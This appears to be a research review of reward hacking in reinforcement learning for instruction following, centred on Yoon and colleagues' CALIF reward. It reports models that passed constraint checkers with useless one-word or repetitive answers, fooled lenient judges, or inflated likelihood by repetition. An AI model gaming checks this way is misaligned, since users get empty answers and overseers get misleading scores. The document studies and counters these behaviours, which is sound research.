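The damage such errors can do depends on how the reward combines the judge with the code. In IFDecorator, the intent check can only take away a reward that the other checks would have given. If the model learns to fool it completely, training proceeds roughly as it would have without it. In VerIF and RIFL, the judge can grant rewards by itself, so a response with a phrase that fools the judge can be rewarded even when it breaks the constraint. The intent check is therefore the safer use of a judge, although it may also reject good answers that a constraint has made awkward. It cannot replace a judge of tone or style, because no program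 can check those constraints.

The quality of the judge matters most there, and more so in longer runs. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Performance peaked at step 200 with the weak judge and was still rising at the end with the strong one. On medical prompts, the weak judge was initially wrong about roughly 39% of the criteria it newly credited, and this share rose by around 25 points during training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) similarly found that deliberately lenient checkers lowered the true reward of a 4B model, in a setting where an exact check was available for comparison.

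Without an exact check, a developer can have a stronger judge rescore a sample of responses every few hundred steps. If the training reward keeps rising while the stronger judge's scores level off, the model has probably started to exploit the weaker judge used in training. Some researchers avoid using a judge. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), for example, compares judge rewards with a reward based on likelihood.

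## Passing the checks without answering the request

The flower-shop answer made of repeated keywords passed every check and was useless. Pyatkin and colleagues also found that answers got lower quality ratings after IF-RLVR, but they did not measure how much of the drop came from empty answers and how much from obeying awkward constraints. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (October 2026), Yoon, Seo and colleagues compared constraint satisfaction with response quality, first in existing models and then in their own training runs. They also proposed CALIF, a reward meant to protect quality without a judge model.

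### The gap in existing models

In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro was given an IFBench request without its constraint and wrote a substantial explanation, which received an average quality rating of 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model answered only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". This answer passes the check, but its quality rating is 2.00. The constraint was easy to meet, since an ordinary explanation can include five numbers.

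A benchmark that only runs checkers would give full marks to an answer that passes the checks but ignores the request. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an IFEval prompt that asks for a story. The program checks only how often the letter "i" appears, so a response of a single letter would pass.

Yoon and colleagues rated the quality of existing models' responses by averaging scores from three judges: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each judge scored how well a response answered the request, ignoring the constraints, on a scale from 1 to 10. Constraint satisfaction is the usual prompt-level loose accuracy on IFBench.

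Among the frontier models compared, those that met more constraints tended to have lower quality ratings. All the models scored well when they were given only the request, so these models were not worse at answering in general. Adding the constraint lowered the ratings, especially for the models that met the most constraints.

This pattern is weak evidence of reward hacking. Obeying a constraint may force a model to write something more awkward, while a model that ignores it can answer normally and the judges won't mark it down. So some link between obedience and low ratings would appear even if no model took shortcuts. The pattern still matters to anyone reading a leaderboard. Artificial Analysis, for example, measures instruction following only by constraint satisfaction on IFBench, so the five-number answer would count as a success.

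The Olmo 3 models allow a better comparison because Ai2 released checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Yoon and colleagues tested three pairs, and in each one the later checkpoint met more constraints but gave lower-quality answers. The earlier DPO checkpoint, when given only the request, also assigned lower probability to the later checkpoint's answers than to its own.

Ettinger and colleagues reported that mixing constraint prompts with math, code and chat can preserve chat quality. The two findings are compatible because they measured chat quality with AlpacaEval 2, where most requests have no checkable constraint. A model could answer those requests well and still write poor answers whenever a constraint appears. However, the Olmo 3 pairs cannot show which reward caused the drop, because the same stage used all four kinds of reward.

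### Constraint rewards alone, in five settings

To isolate the constraint reward, Yoon and colleagues ran IF-RLVR on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each in thinking and non-thinking mode, and on the Tülu 3 8B DPO model. They trained on Ai2's released multi-constraint prompts, using GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt and a weak KL penalty (β of 0.001). The reward was the share of constraints met. GPT-5.6 Sol rated response quality by itself in these experiments.

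On average over the five settings, constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93, but response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell in every setting. For Qwen3-1.7B in non-thinking mode, the average response shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

IF-RLVR had its largest effects on IFBench's word-level constraints, such as using no word more than a set number of times, which the starting models did worst on. Constraint satisfaction rose most on these constraints, quality fell most, and responses became much shorter. A short response is an easy way to pass, as it was in the experiments by Wei and colleagues.

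In one extreme example, the user asked what a Python function does and told the model not to repeat any word more than five times. The starting model explained the function in three sentences, met the constraint, and got a rating of 7. After IF-RLVR, the model's entire response was "config", which also met the constraint but got a rating of 1.

Quality also fell by an average of 1.26 points on IFBench prompts where the model passed the checks both before and after IF-RLVR, even though its results on those checks had no room to improve. On prompts where the model failed before training and passed afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points.

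The judge's instructions may exaggerate these losses somewhat. The criteria include depth and creativity as well as helpfulness, relevance and accuracy, so a short but adequate answer could lose points. They also include how well the response meets "the specified constraints", although the request shown to the judge has no constraint. Yoon and colleagues report no human ratings that would show how much this matters. But "config" would not count as an explanation however the instructions were worded.

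### The same shortcut in a separate experiment

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), mostly from AI21 Labs, found the same behaviour in another model. In *LIFT*, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on the IFTrain constraints with GRPO and measured the length of its answers to held-out prompts.

| | Before training | Step 180 | Step 390 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median answer length (words) | 114 | 28.5 | 18 |
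| Answers under 30 words with a reward of at least 0.8 | – | 28.5% | 38% |

By step 180, the IFBench score had risen from 27.0 to 43.0, while the AdvancedIF score had fallen from 39.2 to 37.4. Someone who looked only at IFBench would conclude that the training had worked very well.

In one held-out example, the user asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word repeated more than four times. The model wrote only "China" and earned the full reward. Another prompt asked how many solutions an equation has and required quotation marks nested three levels deep. The model produced a long run of ascending numbers in alternating quotation marks, up to 427, without giving the correct answer, 1,771.

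Goldstein and colleagues built their own training set, LIFT-Train, to avoid this. The model drafts documents in which each section must cover specified content, and a judge model assesses that coverage as part of the reward. Qwen2.5-7B trained on this set showed no such collapse in length, and none of its high-reward answers had fewer than 30 words. Rewarding content prevented the shortcut but barely improved scores on outside tests, with IFBench rising by 0.8 points, or about two prompts, and AdvancedIF by 0.9.

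The tasks also differ, in that drafting documents gives a model more reason to write at length. To reduce this difference, the team trained on a version without section outlines, which is closer in form to IFTrain, and again saw no collapse, though the topics still differed.

### The idea behind CALIF

CALIF stands for Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following. It uses the starting model's own probabilities to detect answers that ignore the request. The argument begins with Bayes' rule. For a request x, a constraint c and a response y,

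$$p(y\mid x,c)\ \propto\ p(c\mid x,y)\times p(y\mid x)$$

The left side is the probability of a response given both the request and the constraint. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and it lets us leave out a divisor that is the same for every response. Two factors determine which response is most probable. The first is whether the response meets the constraint, which the checker stands in for. The second is how likely the response would be as an answer to the request alone, which the IF-RLVR reward leaves out. "config" meets the constraint, but a model asked only to explain the function would hardly ever write it.

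Yoon and colleagues estimate the second factor by the average log-probability of the response's tokens:

$$\ell(y;x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here π_ref is the model before training, given the request without the constraint. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average log-probability per token was −1.50 before training, equivalent to a typical token probability of about 22%. After IF-RLVR, it was −5.91, or about 0.3%.

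Averaging log-probability over tokens departs from Bayes' rule, which uses the probability of the whole response. That probability shrinks with every token, so the rule would favour short responses. A 300-token explanation at −1.5 per token has a total log-probability of −450, so the rule could rank it below a one-word response with a total of −10. Bayes' rule motivates CALIF, but the evidence for it has to come from the experiments.

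### Two bounds and three cases

A high likelihood doesn't guarantee a good answer either, since repetitive text is very predictable. CALIF therefore aims for a likelihood within a range. Before training, the starting model writes one response to the full prompt and another to the request alone. Both responses get a likelihood score as answers to the request alone. The first response's score, ℓ₀, is the lower bound, and the second's, ℓ₁, is the upper bound.

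If v is the share of constraints that a rollout meets and ℓ is its likelihood score, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + \alpha & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

with the bonus α set to 0.1. A rollout within the range that meets no constraint also earns 0. When the two bounds come out in the wrong order, a rollout keeps its ordinary reward up to ℓ₁ and earns nothing above it. For thinking models, only the final answer counts towards the likelihood.

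Suppose the bounds for a prompt with one constraint are −1.6 and −1.0, and the model produces four rollouts:

| Rollout | Likelihood score | Reward from checker alone | CALIF reward | CALIF advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, full answer | −1.3 | 1 | 1.1 | +1.09 |
| Passes, single word | −6.0 | 1 | 1 | +0.90 |
| Passes, one phrase repeated | −0.4 | 1 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Fails, full answer | −1.2 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |

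CALIF removes the reward for the repeated phrase. The single word still earns nearly as much as the full answer, so training on this group would make single-word answers more likely.

Like the preference score in Nemotron-Cascade, the bonus has a much larger effect when all the rollouts pass. If two are full answers and two are single words, the CALIF rewards are 1.1, 1.1, 1 and 1, and GRPO rescales these to advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The pressure towards full answers should therefore grow as the model learns to pass the checks.

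This would explain why every value of α that Yoon and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 1, improved constraint satisfaction on Qwen3-1.7B while keeping quality near its starting level. When nothing else separates the rollouts in a group, GRPO magnifies a bonus of 0.001 as much as a bonus of 1. Larger values of α reduced the gain in constraint satisfaction. On a prompt with five constraints, each is worth 0.2, so with α at 1, a rollout in the range that meets one constraint earns 1.2, while a rollout below the range that meets all five earns 1.

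### What CALIF keeps and what it gives up

These are the averages over the five settings on IFBench:

| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| IF-RLVR | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF improved constraint satisfaction while keeping quality at about its starting level. But its gain on IFBench was 7.66 points, 57% less than IF-RLVR's 17.95. That is about 23 more of the benchmark's 300 prompts for CALIF, compared with about 54 for IF-RLVR. On Qwen3-1.7B in non-thinking mode, CALIF's gain was about two-thirds smaller than IF-RLVR's.

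Some of the lost passes had little value to users, since "config" doesn't help them. It would be more useful to know how many responses both meet the constraint and answer the request well. Yoon and colleagues do not report this, so we can't tell how many good, compliant answers CALIF missed.

The design of the reward may explain some of the loss. A severe constraint forces unusual text, which lowers the likelihood score of even a good answer that follows it. A response from the starting model sets the lower bound, and if that response ignored the constraint, the bound will reflect ordinary text. An answer that meets every constraint may then fall below the bound and get no bonus, while a more ordinary answer that meets only some of them gets one. CALIF would therefore reward full compliance less on the prompts where it is hardest.

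The team also had GPT-5.6 Sol compare responses from the two methods directly, showing it each pair in both orders. CALIF won 1,065 of 1,500 comparisons, lost 222 and tied 213. This confirms that the model picks CALIF's answers more often, but it isn't independent of the ratings, because the same model produced them.

In one comparison, the user asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads as a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The IF-RLVR model listed the four terms with "!?!?" before each but defined none. The CALIF model used the same marks and defined each term.

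### Why a plain likelihood bonus fails

A simpler reward would add a bonus that rises with likelihood and has no set range. Yoon and colleagues tested this reward on Qwen3-1.7B in non-thinking mode. They also tested CALIF with each of its bounds removed in turn.

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Likelihood score | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
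| Checkers only (IF-RLVR) | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Plain likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

The plain bonus produced the worst answers. The model switched to a different form of reward hacking by repeating itself, which makes each token easy to predict. Responses more than tripled in length, and only 17.7% of their two-token sequences were distinct, down from 71.3% before training.

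Without the lower bound, the results were almost the same as for IF-RLVR. This makes sense because every passing response below the upper bound then gets the same bonus, even if it is a single word. Without the upper bound, quality fell less, to about half a point below its starting level.

Each bound comes from a single random sample, so an unlucky sample could misplace it. To test this, the team estimated each bound from eight samples and tried a narrower and a wider range. Quality was 4.04 and 4.00, and constraint satisfaction was 28.67 and 30.67. Exactly where the bounds sit doesn't seem to matter much, at least for this model.

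### A stronger KL penalty and judge rewards

A stronger KL penalty can also protect quality, without any new reward. Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with seven values of the penalty's coefficient, β, from 0 to 0.05. Higher values protected quality, which matched the starting model's 3.98 at 0.05. But at that setting constraint satisfaction was only 23.00, a gain of about two prompts. CALIF gained about 20 prompts at nearly the same quality.

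The KL penalty is a poor fit for this problem because it compares the model with the starting model on the full prompt, including the constraint. If the starting model usually broke the constraint, the penalty discourages the model from learning to obey it as well as from writing nonsense. CALIF depends only on how well the response fits the request. It also kept quality near its starting level without the KL penalty.

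The team then compared CALIF with two judge rewards. Each gave the same bonus of 0.1 to any response that met at least one constraint and scored above the judge's average. One judge was the starting model, and the other was the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Reward | Tülu 3 8B: constraints | Tülu 3 8B: quality | Qwen3-4B thinking: constraints | Qwen3-4B thinking: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALIF | 29.78 | 5.23 | 43.33 | 4.95 |
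| Starting model as judge | 28.11 | 4.64 | 39.33 | 5.23 |
| Larger judge | 26.89 | 5.43 | 41.00 | 5.32 |

The larger judge gave the best quality for both models, and CALIF met the most constraints. Across 11 measures, including those from three other instruction-following benchmarks, CALIF beat both judges on 10 for Tülu and 7 for Qwen. The quality column favours the judge rewards because those rewards trained the models with the same instructions that the team later used for the ratings.

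CALIF's practical advantage is that it needs no judge to store or run, and at most one extra pass of the starting model over each response. But many of the differences are small, particularly for Qwen, and the comparison covers only one kind of judge reward. Guo and colleagues used an intent check that removes the whole reward when a response doesn't address the intent of the request, a much stronger penalty than withholding 0.1.

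### Is lower quality the price of obeying?

Some constraints make a good answer impossible, such as the two in IFBench that forbid the model from answering the request. A full chapter of history that uses no word more than four times is hardly possible either, since "the" would exceed the limit within a few sentences. A judge shown the request without the constraints will mark down any response that obeys them. The drop in quality after IF-RLVR could therefore be a result of following the user's constraints.

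The prompts that the model passed both before and after training are the best test of this explanation. The starting model had already met the constraints on these prompts with better answers, so the constraints didn't require worse ones. This explanation therefore can't account for the average loss of 1.26 points. It also can't account for "config", since the starting model had explained the function under the same rule.

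On prompts that the model newly passed, the need to satisfy the constraints more plausibly explains some of the loss in quality. Quality fell by 2.05 points there under IF-RLVR and by only 0.28 under CALIF. This gap of 1.77 points suggests that much of IF-RLVR's loss was avoidable, but it could overstate how much, because the two methods newly passed different prompts. CALIF newly passed fewer, and they may have been ones where satisfying the constraints did little harm to quality. Comparing quality only on the prompts that both methods newly passed would fix this, but Yoon and colleagues don't report that comparison.

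A constraint can also harm an answer by distracting the model, even when the constraint is easy to obey. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, tested this with tasks that a model had already solved. They wrote five constraints that the model's correct answer already met, such as having a certain length or using a certain word, and added them to the prompt. A correct answer could therefore satisfy all five.

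Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 91.4% of these tasks on average across math, question answering and code, and GLM-Z1-32B solved 64.9%. Part of this loss comes from rewording the prompt. When Qi and colleagues reworded math prompts to make them as long as the constrained ones, without adding constraints, six models still solved between 92.6% and 97.9%. With constraints, the same models solved about 3 to 8 percentage points fewer.

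These results further weaken the explanation that lower quality is a necessary tradeoff for meeting constraints, though they cover only tasks with a correct answer, while many IFBench requests are open-ended. They also show that a drop in quality isn't always gaming, since these models weren't being rewarded during the test. Distraction could therefore partly explain why frontier models' ratings fell as soon as a constraint appeared. It explains the matched training runs less convincingly, because the starting model saw the same constraints and still wrote better answers.

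### Thinking and non-thinking modes

In Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues suspected that a model is more likely to game the checker when it reasons before answering. The Qwen3 runs suggest the opposite. Yoon and colleagues tested every model on AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, which use judges to assess a wider range of requirements than the training checkers cover. The table gives the share of AdvancedIF responses that met every criterion and ComplexBench's score for usefulness and factual accuracy.

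| Model | AdvancedIF: before | IF-RLVR | CALIF | Usefulness: before | IF-RLVR | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.08 | 12.44 | 19.32 | 51.09 | 40.93 | 51.69 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 23.88 | 23.63 | 26.53 | 54.86 | 50.91 | 55.04 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.85 | 29.02 | 34.08 | 60.31 | 52.64 | 59.39 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 41.13 | 44.61 | 46.19 | 63.27 | 62.60 | 63.16 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | 27.69 | 28.44 | 32.92 | 58.89 | 49.99 | 58.60 |

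IF-RLVR raised Qwen3-4B's AdvancedIF score by 3.48 points in thinking mode and lowered it by 1.83 in non-thinking mode. It also reduced usefulness less in thinking mode for both model sizes. Across the nine measures from the three benchmarks, IF-RLVR beat the starting Qwen3 models in 9 of 18 comparisons with thinking and 3 of 18 without it. Tülu, which doesn't write a long reasoning trace, improved on 2 of the 9 measures.

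Response quality on IFBench fell both with and without thinking, so thinking did not prevent the shortcuts. But the judge's direct comparisons suggest that the loss was smaller with thinking. CALIF's win rates against IF-RLVR, with a tie counted as half a win, were 72% and 74% with thinking and 82% and 79% without it.

A reasoning trace may give the model another way to earn the reward, by planning an answer that meets the constraints. Writing less may be easier for a model that answers directly. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) provides some support for this. It tested five Qwen3 models on IFEval with thinking on and off. Thinking lowered the average score by 0.55 to 3.52 points, but it helped with constraints that need planning, such as counting or coordinating parts of the response, and hurt with those that need exact local form. These models had no additional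 constraint training, so the results don't show how training would use thinking.

Yoon and colleagues also used different training settings for the two modes. Thinking runs had a limit of 8,192 tokens instead of 2,048 and twice the learning rate. Qwen3-4B trained for three passes over the data with thinking and four without. The Nemotron-Cascade model was larger, and its reward included a preference score in thinking mode, so the two studies don't test the same thing.

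CALIF did better than the starting model in 40 of the 45 comparisons across all five settings, and better than IF-RLVR in 41. In the other four, IF-RLVR was ahead on ComplexBench's format score, the measure closest to what the checkers reward. This is good evidence that CALIF's gains extend beyond the checks it trains on. But the largest model had 8 billion parameters, and the reported variation comes from repeating the tests three times, not from repeating the training. The paper also reports no math scores, so these runs don't show whether CALIF would preserve a reasoning model's math ability while it learns to follow constraints.
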